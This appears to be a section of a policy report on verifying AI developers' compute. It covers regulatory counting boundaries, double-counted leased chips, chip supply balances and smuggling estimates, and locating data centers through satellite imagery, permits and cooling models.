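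Inference is harder to classify now that developers use their own models for research. Anthropic's R&D costs include its internal use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If a developer counted the compute for these agents as inference, its declared R&D compute could fall as a share of the total even as it automated more of its research.

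Some inference also runs on other companies' computers. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and OpenAI's reported inference spending presumably excludes this use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including it would raise OpenAI's total compute by around 25%, and by 50% at most. OpenAI receives part of the revenue but does not control the machines, so an account based on control would leave them out, much as it would leave out a plant that a partner operates.

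A country's total can also leave out computing that its users do in other countries. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute rises by about a million H100 equivalents if it includes the chips that Chinese users rent abroad. A territorial account would omit those chips, just as a territorial emissions inventory omits the emissions from making imported goods.

### What the EU counts toward its threshold

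The EU's AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to the Act's preamble, this includes activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples). Reinforcement learning also fits this description, but serving customers and running evaluations that only measure what the model can do don't.

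Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 10^24 to generate synthetic training data. Pre-training alone is below the EU threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10^25 is above it. California's SB 53, which has a higher threshold, counts the original training run and later modifications, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but does not mention synthetic data. A narrow reading of SB 53 would leave out the operations used to generate that data, giving a total of 9.5 × 10^24 for the same model.

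The EU's boundary is therefore fairly wide, but it is drawn around a single model rather than all of a company's computing. Small experiments that only help a developer choose settings are hard to attribute to any one model, and an abandoned run may contribute nothing to the model the company releases. The preamble also leaves open whether the compute for generating synthetic data includes the compute used to train the model that produced the data.

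Cumulative figures for models that share a base model cannot be added together, either. If a developer trains a base model with 4 × 10^25 operations and then makes two specialized versions with another 5 × 10^24 each, the three models have cumulative totals of 4, 4.5 and 4.5 × 10^25. These add up to 1.3 × 10^26, although the developer performed only 5 × 10^25 operations. Denain and Wu avoid this error by counting a shared base model once.

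The Commission's guidelines have a separate rule for companies that modify another developer's model. A company takes on a provider's duties, for the modification only, if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If it cannot find out how much compute the original used, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead (about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk).

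The rule spares thousands of small companies from filing paperwork for minor changes. But if three companies in turn modify a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, and each adds 9 × 10^24, none of them becomes a provider, because each change uses less than a third of the original amount. The final model has 5.7 × 10^25 operations behind it, almost half of which nobody had to declare.

### One data center in two companies' accounts

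Rented chips can be declared by both their owner and the renter, or by neither. In May 2026, SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic. The original price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). Epoch AI reports that the deal covered part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips.

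The number that a regulator would get for Colossus 1 depends on the question:

| Question to each company | SpaceX's answer (H100e) | Anthropic's answer (H100e) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much do you own? | 300,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| How much do you use? | 0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| How much do you own or use? | 300,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| How much do you own and use yourself? | 0 | 0 | 0 |

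All eight answers are true, but the site, one of the world's larger AI data centers, is counted twice under the third question and left out under the fourth.

SpaceX has since published more figures, but they do not fully show who uses how much of its computing capacity. It had 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue*. The companies renting capacity from it include Anthropic, Google and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, according to Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026). But its quarterly filing refers to its largest customers only as A and B. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports that Bloomberg's source identified B as Anthropic.

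Customer B provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, or about $5 billion. The price agreed in May would have come to $3.75 billion for the quarter, so if B is Anthropic, it was probably renting more by then. Anthropic's filing also suggests growth, because it puts the payments at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which the company expects in December. An outsider can see from these figures that the arrangement has grown, but not how many chips were added.

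The chips in Google's lease are easier to count but still difficult to convert to H100 equivalents (H100e). Mathur reports in *Why Google's SpaceX deal signals the rise of the AI compute landlord* that Google will pay $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026 to June 2029. That would be 110,000 H100e if they were all H100s, but about 275,000 if they were all B200s. Google also rents out computing capacity. If it rented some of these chips to its own customers, a good account of who uses the computing would have to trace them through two leases.

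Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for the two approaches. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the company that rents them out, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) assigns them to the developer that has the use of them. By ownership, Google led the world at the end of 2025 with around 5 million H100e, and Anthropic had very little. The user estimates, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents, look quite different:

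| Developer | Estimated use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

These estimates predate the SpaceX leases. Counting Colossus 1 under its new user, Anthropic, would raise Anthropic's figure by about a quarter and cut SpaceXAI's roughly in half, while the ownership data would stay the same.

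SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it mostly used its own data centers, which Epoch had studied closely. Google DeepMind has the widest because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between its AI lab, its cloud customers and services such as search. User accounts are especially weak for the largest technology companies because a transfer between two departments may leave only an internal record, without the contract and payment that a lease between two companies would leave.

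Subtracting the datasets from each other also cannot reveal hidden compute. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, far less than the world's total, but most of the remainder has ordinary explanations, including other AI companies, scientific models and the systems that choose advertisements.

### Remedies from emissions accounting

National emissions inventories use fixed categories, so cement production appears in the same place in every country's report. AI developers have no standard categories for reporting compute. OpenAI's figures for 2024 separated compute "to train models" from "research compute amortization", and Epoch AI could not establish exactly what the labels meant. A regulator could require separate figures for pre-training, later training, data generation, experiments and abandoned runs, internal inference, and serving customers.

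These categories would help most if, together with idle time, they had to add up to all the chip-hours the developer had available. A developer could then no longer hide experiments by leaving them out of "training", because it would have to report the hours elsewhere, though it could still put them in the wrong category. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it divides the cost. An auditor would need the scheduling records to check such a division, and even these might not show what a job was for.

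Memo items suit computing that a regulator should know about but should not add to the total. A student model's declaration could list its teacher's training compute this way, and OpenAI could list the inference that Microsoft runs. However, a company that distilled a competitor's model without permission would probably not know the teacher's compute and would have good reason not to mention the teacher. Governments may also do less about computing that is left out of the total. Countries report emissions from international transport, but because these emissions count toward no country's total, governments have mostly left them to two specialized UN agencies.

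For rented chips, the obvious remedy is to require both the owner and the user to report them. The GHG Protocol already asks many companies for two scope 2 figures, one based on the local grid's average emissions and one based on the company's electricity contracts. Under a similar rule for AI, SpaceX would list the capacity it leased to Anthropic, and Anthropic would list what it leased from SpaceX. Both would give the site, chip models and dates, so a regulator could match the entries and ask about any difference.

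The dates matter because a count on 31 December 2026 would assign all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, although the lease began only in May. Counting chip-hours would divide the year correctly. Companies would object to publishing their customers' names, but they could give the names to the regulator in confidence. Matching would be less useful if the landlord and tenant had agreed to hide the same chips or were parts of one company.

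Emissions rules also require countries to explain what they leave out. A country fills what would be an empty cell in its inventory with a code, such as "NE" for a source it has not estimated or "IE" for one it has included elsewhere, and must give the reason or the other location. AI disclosures could easily use similar codes. A regulator who read "Included elsewhere: Microsoft" would know where to look for the missing inference, whereas a blank could mean that there was none.

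Under the Paris Agreement's rules, a country may generally leave out a source as insignificant only if its emissions are below both 0.05% of the national total and 500,000 tonnes. All such sources together must stay below 0.1% of the national total. Developing countries that need flexibility can use higher limits. An equivalent rule for AI would have to be at least as strict. For a developer that performs 10^27 operations a year, 0.05% is 5 × 10^23, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for a single model. An allowance of 5% would be 5 × 10^25, which would let the developer leave out a training run five times the threshold.

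## Can reported compute be reconciled with the chips made and sold?

Companies could follow every boundary rule and still leave out chips that no regulator knows about. To notice the omission, a regulator needs a total that doesn't depend on what the companies declare. Countries compiling emissions inventories have such a total for fossil fuels, because they can estimate how much coal, oil and gas they burned from how much they produced and traded. Chip makers' records could provide a similar check on AI computing.

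### The reference approach and China's missing coal

Compilers usually calculate carbon dioxide from fuel by adding up what power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burned. The IPCC also asks for a second estimate, the reference approach, which ignores who burned the fuel and starts from the supply:

apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − fuel for international transport − additions to stocks

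The compiler multiplies the result by the fuel's carbon content and subtracts the carbon that ends up in products such as plastics. According to the IPCC's 2006 guidelines, the two estimates typically differ by 5% or less. A bigger gap is a reason to look for missing users or for errors in the supply figures.

China's coal statistics are a good test of the method. In 2015, after a national economic census, the country's statistics bureau raised its figure for coal consumption in 2012 by about 590 million tonnes, or 17%. Burning that much coal releases roughly a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than Germany emits in a year. (In energy terms the correction was about 14%, because the quality of coal varies.)

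| Coal in China, 2012 (billion tonnes) | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 3.65 | 3.95 |
| Net imports | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Total supply | 3.93 | 4.23 |
| Reported consumption | 3.53 | 4.12 |
| Difference, including changes in stocks | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Before the revision, supply exceeded reported consumption by about 10%. Growing stockpiles could explain some of this, but the gap was a good reason to doubt the consumption figure. The gap was smaller than the eventual correction because the bureau had also understated production by about 300 million tonnes, and coal missing from both figures does not change the difference between them. A chip balance would likewise miss chips left out of both figures, so the production figures should come from somebody other than the chips' owners.

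### A balance for chips

For AI chips, the equivalent calculation over a year is:

opening stock + production − retirements = declared holdings + residual

Suppose the world has 10 million chips at the start of the year, makers produce 6 million and owners scrap 500,000. There should be 15.5 million at the end of the year, so if owners declare 14.8 million, the residual is 700,000. Those chips may be in warehouses or on their way to customers, or someone may be hiding them. Errors also change the residual. If the owner and the renter both declare the same chips, the residual shrinks and may conceal a real gap. The calculation for a single country would also add imports and subtract exports.

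Nuclear inspectors draw up the same balance for uranium and plutonium, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Chips are easier to account for than powders and liquids because each chip is a separate object that its maker can mark with a serial number.

The balance is feasible mainly because so few companies make the parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only three firms produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. TSMC makes most advanced processors and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins them to the memory, which no other supplier offers at a comparable scale. A verifier would have to cover a handful of factories, whereas China's statisticians had to cover thousands of coal mines.

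### Evidence from components, accounts and customs

The closest thing to a chip balance today is a dataset that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presented in May. It compares the world's supply of three components with the amounts that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon needed for their chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four designers used:

| Component | Share of supply | Typical yield |
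|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers (the silicon discs from which makers cut processors) | about 10% | 50–85% |
| Advanced packaging | about 87% | 95–99% on mature lines |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 90% | Not given |

Packaging and memory are much better checks than wafers. Most advanced wafers go into phones and other products, so a secret order for AI chips would be hard to distinguish from the rest. Yield, the share of output that works, is also less certain for processors than for packaging. If a factory makes enough processors for a million chips, the working ones may be enough for between 500,000 and 850,000. If a million sets of working parts enter a mature packaging line, at least 950,000 finished chips should come out.

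The component balance has already picked up one event, the reported stockpiling of memory by Chinese companies before US export controls took effect in December 2024. In the last quarter of that year, the four designers' needs left 36% of the HBM supply unexplained, or about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the next quarter. An outside estimate of one month's exports to Chinese companies would account for $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. No one could have identified the buyers from the unexplained share alone, because it also includes unused capacity, designers that Epoch does not track and errors in the estimates.

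The delay between making a chip and selling it complicates this comparison. A chip is packaged with its memory about eight weeks before its maker sells it, and some chips stay unsold for much longer. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, equivalent to the same number of H100s because the two chips are equally fast at arithmetic. An analyst who compared production with sales without knowing about this inventory could easily have concluded that the chips had been diverted.

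Other chips have been sold but are not yet running. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. If each chip took eight weeks to go into operation, about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from Broadcom alone would be between the factory and a working data center at any time. Reconciling reported compute with chip sales requires a rule about who declares these chips.

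Customs records could show which countries the chips went to, but they use broad categories. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports under the code for processors and controllers at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from data-center computing in roughly the same year was $38.9 billion, so most of that trade was unrelated to AI. Many AI chips are also shipped inside servers, which have a different code, and the same goods may cross several borders.

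Comparing records from both ends of a trade can be more informative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from one country in 2024–25, while that country recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with smuggling. Trade statistics also often differ for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

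### How Epoch AI estimates sales and ownership

Nvidia does not publish the number of chips it sells, so Epoch AI estimates it from the company's revenue. Nvidia's data-center computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch splits the revenue among chip types, drawing on Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price per chip. For example, $12 billion in quarterly revenue from one type would mean 400,000 chips at $30,000 each, or 300,000 at $40,000 each.

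Google and Amazon design chips mostly for their own data centers, so there is often no sale to the final user. For Google, Epoch uses Broadcom's accounts to estimate the number of TPUs. Broadcom expected $10.7 billion of AI chip revenue in its second fiscal quarter of 2026. Epoch removed 40% for networking equipment and attributed 85% of the rest to TPUs, which leaves about $5.5 billion. Both percentages are uncertain. If TPUs' share were 75%, the estimated number of TPUs would be 12% lower.

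Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some shipments, and the least in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch estimated 390,000 Trainium chips, give or take 30%, by extending Amazon's earlier growth.

The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia regularly reports what share of its data-center revenue comes from "hyperscalers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and Meta. Analysts' estimates and news of large purchases help divide that share among the five. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) concludes that these five companies owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

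This is an allocation of sales, so the figures for the owners and a final "Other" category always add up to the total. It cannot reveal chips that are missing from the sales data. Reconciliation would need the owners' own declarations, and few exist. OpenAI is a partial exception. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that the company disclosed using 0.6 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2024. At the range of ratios for the data centers described earlier, that could be 300,000 to 700,000 H100e, nearly all of which OpenAI rents.

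### What is in the residual?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to estimate how much computing is unaccounted for:

| Category | Amount (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 | 78% |
| Attributed to China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 | 100% |

They describe these as chips, but the figures must be H100-equivalents (H100e). According to Epoch, Google's roughly 5 million H100e are about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The Chinese figure is even clearer evidence. ChinaTalk reports that China bought about 1.5 million H20 chips, which is more than the table's 1.12 million but equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's figures for China's legal imports and Huawei's chips add up to about 3.2 million chips, or 1.16 million H100e, which is close to the table's figure.

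The unit affects what a verifier would have to look for. A million H100e could be 400,000 of Nvidia's B200s or nearly 7 million H20s, and the H20s would need far more buildings and power.

Most of the 3.36 million H100e probably belongs to ordinary companies. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud providers, businesses that buy their own chips, research laboratories and projects backed by foreign governments in this category. CoreWeave, the largest of the smaller cloud providers, probably owned more than xAI's total of around 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so it alone might explain a fifth of the category.

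Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further research could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They based the figure on judgment rather than calculation, and it rules out very little, because a million H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, 600 times the EU's threshold for a single model.

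Epoch's newer customs-based estimates, from October 2026, suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate for China is nearly twice its share in the table, but the two are compatible. Adding Epoch's central estimate for diverted chips (660,000 H100e) and ChinaTalk's estimate for smaller Chinese chip makers (about 200,000) to the table's 1.12 million gives almost 2 million, or about 10% of the total. The match is only approximate because the customs estimates cover a later period.

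### How uncertainty limits the result

The residual is a small difference between two large numbers, so modest errors in either can exceed it. Independent errors combine by the same square-root formula as in emissions estimates, but in H100e instead of percentages. Suppose the total is 20.2 million H100e, give or take 10%, and the holdings are 16.8 million, give or take 500,000. The residual is then 3.4 million, give or take √(2.02² + 0.5²), or 2.1 million. Even perfect declarations of holdings would reduce the uncertainty only to 2.0 million, so a verifier should focus on the production data first.

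These error margins are invented, but real ones are not obviously smaller. Epoch estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range is 1.4 million wide, or about 40% of the "Other" category. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) also corrected an error in how it treated Oracle's chips. The error had inflated both "Other" and the total by around a million H100e, which was only 5% of the total but almost a third of a residual of 3.4 million.

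A cluster of 100,000 H100e would be 0.5% of the total, far too little to notice in today's figures. Yet it could perform about 6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, 60 times the EU's threshold. Public data can therefore help detect hidden computing on the scale of a large company or a country, but not a hidden cluster of this size.

Most of this uncertainty comes from working without the factories' records. TSMC knows how many chips it packages, and Nvidia knows how many it ships to each customer. If both gave a verifier the chips' serial numbers, the count of new chips could be nearly exact. Koopmanschap and Barten favor tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. They also expect this kind of control to hold up better at lower compute limits than searching for hidden sites. But their analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, and chip makers would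 be reluctant to disclose their customers.

### Chips diverted from export controls

Some chips are missing from their recorded owners' holdings because they reached China in violation of US export controls. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from June 2025 by a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at tens to hundreds of thousands. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) compares later estimates and converts them to a common unit:

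| Estimate | Period | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

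The estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk and Epoch both built on CNAS's work. Epoch's estimate is higher partly because Epoch assumed that more of the chips were recent, powerful models.

The ranges are wide because nobody knows what share of the diverted chips has been discovered. Epoch considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If investigators had found 200,000 H100e, the true total would be 250,000 at a discovery rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. Epoch tries to narrow the range with a second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. Their closeness is somewhat reassuring, although both depend heavily on press reports.

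Nvidia sold these chips before anyone diverted them, so the world total includes them. They may be counted under "Other" or attributed to a company that no longer has them. If they were all counted under "Other", they would make up 9% to 48% of that category, based on Epoch's range. The global balance could therefore look sound even if the balance for China was badly wrong. Declarations by owners would help, because a company that had passed on its chips would have to explain to an inspector why it could not produce them.

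Changes in export policy can matter as much as diversion. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that a rule introduced in January could permit legal exports of up to a million chips to China, although the US government tightened its controls again in November. Licensed exports are much easier to reconcile than diverted chips, since the seller, the buyer and the licensing authority should all have a record of the export.

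### Chips made in China

A balance that relied on TSMC and Nvidia would miss chips from Chinese factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch expects from Nvidia this year, but enough for eight clusters the size of 100,000 H100s.

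Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a CNAS average of 390,000 H200-equivalents for 2026, less than half of Epoch's figure. But Epoch's number of units matches a Wall Street Journal report about Huawei's plans.

Because few figures are published, Epoch infers Huawei's output largely from its supply of memory. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks by the end of 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. This stockpile let Huawei produce far more chips than China's own HBM factories could support, so an analyst who looked only at those factories' current output would have underestimated Huawei's production. About half of Huawei's chips this year probably use a slower type of memory, so a balance based on HBM alone would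 miss them.

Under an agreement, the obvious solution would be for China to open the records of its main chip and memory factories, as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States would also have to do. Each side would want to know that the other's factories had declared everything because, as with China's coal, chips that a country left out of both production and holdings would not affect the residual.

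### Stocks that predate an agreement

Even perfect factory records from now on would not show how many chips already exist. An agreement that began in January 2026 would have had to account for existing chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. One that begins in January 2027 will have to account for more than twice that amount, based on Nvidia's expected output alone. The initial count would also have to include stockpiled components, because a country could turn them into chips later.

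Old sales records would help a verifier reconstruct the opening stock, but chips change hands and some break. ChinaTalk's estimate, for instance, does not account for chips that have burned out. Owners could also hide chips by overstating how many they scrapped. If an owner of a million chips scrapped 30,000 in a year but reported scrapping 50,000, it could move the other 20,000 to a secret site without creating a residual. A verifier could require owners to hand over broken chips, or at least to show the chips' serial numbers before destroying them.

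Koopmanschap and Barten point out that once new chips are under control, the search for hidden ones becomes a one-time task. The undeclared stock could no longer grow, and it would gradually matter less as its chips wore out and newer ones became faster. That might take years, and in the meantime better algorithms could make the old chips more useful.

### Location and use

A small, well-measured residual would be good evidence that the declarations were complete, but it would not show where the chips were. In the data Koopmanschap and Barten used, Epoch had traced 78% of the world's AI compute to an owner but identified the buildings for only 15%. Site data for China are even less complete, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats them as a lower bound.

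A chip's location also doesn't determine who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* notes that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services. If a company declared all of its 200,000 chips, a verifier could confirm the number against the makers' records, but that wouldn't show whether the chips were answering customers' questions at twenty sites or training a forbidden model at one.

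## What can outsiders learn from satellite images, permits and power?

Chip makers' records could help a verifier count the world's AI chips, but they do not show which buildings the chips are in. Satellite images can help locate those buildings. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s is too small to notice in a worldwide chip count, but it needs roughly 140 megawatts of power. Almost all of that power becomes heat, and removing the heat usually takes rows of large fans that a commercial satellite can photograph.

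Several groups track AI data centers using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI publishes its method as well as its estimates, so outsiders can see how it arrives at them.

### How trackers find a data center

Epoch AI's researchers usually start their search for data centers by reading company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. In one case, they learned that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, but not where in the county. They looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land, found some likely buildings and compared them with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, they noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites.

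From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory. The researchers look for three features in combination:

- Cooling units, which are usually boxes with fans on top, on the roof or around the building.
- Backup generators, which form rows of rectangular boxes along the building's sides.
- A substation, where the site connects to the grid. In the United States this is usually an open grey slab with electrical equipment on it, but in China it is often inside a building with cables coming out.

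A large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group.

Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite have pixels 10 meters wide, which is detailed enough to show when a company clears land or adds a roof. To count the fans on a cooling unit, researchers need pixels of about 30 centimeters or less, and they generally have to buy those images. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so it is cheap to check one known site but expensive to search a whole country.

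Permits can supply details that the images lack. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for them. These permits list the number of generators and each one's capacity, and often the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. Companies often install enough generators to run the whole site, so the generators' combined capacity is a rough guide to the site's power. But Epoch AI warns that some of the largest AI data centers have much less backup than this.

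A permit also describes a plan, which may change. For example, Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. An analyst relying only on the permits would have expected the buildings too early, but would still have needed the permits because satellite images could not show how many buildings were coming.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Three formulas then lead from the cooling equipment to the chips:

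IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the site's power usage effectiveness at full capacity. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for others, unless there is evidence for another value. The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside an AI server, and the IT overhead covers computing equipment outside those servers.

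Suppose a site has 100 cooling units that can each remove 1.5 megawatts of heat. With a cooling overhead of 1.1, the IT power is 150 ÷ 1.1, or about 136 megawatts. If each chip uses 1,000 watts and the other two overheads multiply this by 1.74, the site can run about 78,000 chips.

The last step depends on knowing the type of chip, which satellite images cannot show. If the owner has not disclosed it, Epoch AI looks at which chips the company probably acquired about three months before the building opened. The estimate of a site's compute therefore relies partly on the chip sales data. Comparing the sites' total compute with chip sales would not be a fully independent check, because an error about who bought which chips could affect both figures.

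Sometimes the owner has disclosed the number of chips, and Epoch can work backward from that number to estimate the site's power. Epoch considers this more trustworthy than counting fans, although it relies on the owner's number being accurate.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The most precise test concerns a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons a minute carries away 4,396 watts, so that flow equals about 212 megawatts of cooling, which is within 1% of Epoch AI's estimate.

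The match is impressive, but it tests only the first step. The estimates of IT power and compute could still be wrong if Epoch assumed the wrong overheads or chip type.

Epoch AI has six sources on total power for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Some are direct reports of capacity and others come from its own models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch judged 147 the most trustworthy. The campus has eight buildings, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish news report, so the range for the whole site is about 1.1 to 1.5 gigawatts. The difference is about 400 megawatts, of which about 290 would reach the computers at a peak PUE of 1.4, enough for roughly 200,000 H100s.

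A mistake about the type of equipment can have a much larger effect. When Epoch AI analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling units for evaporative towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts. This was unrealistic for a building of that size, and the researchers later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. They could catch the error because it was so large, but a figure 50% too high might have seemed plausible.

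Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, there is a one-in-five chance that the true value is below 71 or above 140. This range is slightly narrower than the 66% to 150% that PurePC reported for the first edition. According to the product specifications, the same cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how its owner runs it.

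Epoch AI could test its model directly against the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and the model was nearly perfect in both. Where Epoch had another reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. These comparisons probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data.

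Climate TRACE, a coalition that former US Vice President Al Gore helped to found, estimates greenhouse gas emissions in a similar way to Epoch's approach. For many power stations, its software checks satellite images for vapor plumes above chimneys and cooling towers, which suggest that the plant is running. The software is trained on plants with published output records, then used to estimate output elsewhere. Multiplying that output by an emission factor gives the emissions. Climate TRACE can calibrate its models against many plants with metered output, whereas almost no data-center operator publishes comparable figures. Converting a coal plant's electricity output to emissions is also easier than converting a data center's power to computing, because the plant's emissions per unit of electricity vary much less than computing per megawatt does.

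Forecasts are less certain than estimates of what already exists. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five US sites would reach a gigawatt of total power during 2026, including Meta Prometheus in May. But Epoch AI's directory later listed Prometheus at 676 megawatts of IT power, or at most about 950 megawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. Construction may have been slower than expected, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimate. The forecast for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was much closer, at the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, compared with a later estimate of 1.475 million.

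### Horinger, a site with few documents

Researchers often have fewer documents to work with outside the United States. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch based its estimate on satellite images, its own cooling model, company disclosures and chip data, and did not mention permits.

The images show when each building began to run. In June 2025, the fans on Building 1 had colored blurs, a sign that they were spinning, because satellite cameras can record each color at a slightly different moment. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above Building 1's cooling towers but not Building 4's, and a crane still stood over Building 4. Epoch AI therefore did not count Building 4 as running until May, when its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. By 18 August, three buildings were running with 170 megawatts of IT power and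 the equivalent of 81,000 H100s.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on the study, describes two checks on the power estimate. Epoch put the capacity of the four buildings with dense cooling, including one that was not yet running, at 286 megawatts. That is 6% below the 304 megawatts the substation can supply and 24% above the 230 megawatts the backup generators can supply. These figures agree reasonably well, since generators do not always cover a site's full load.

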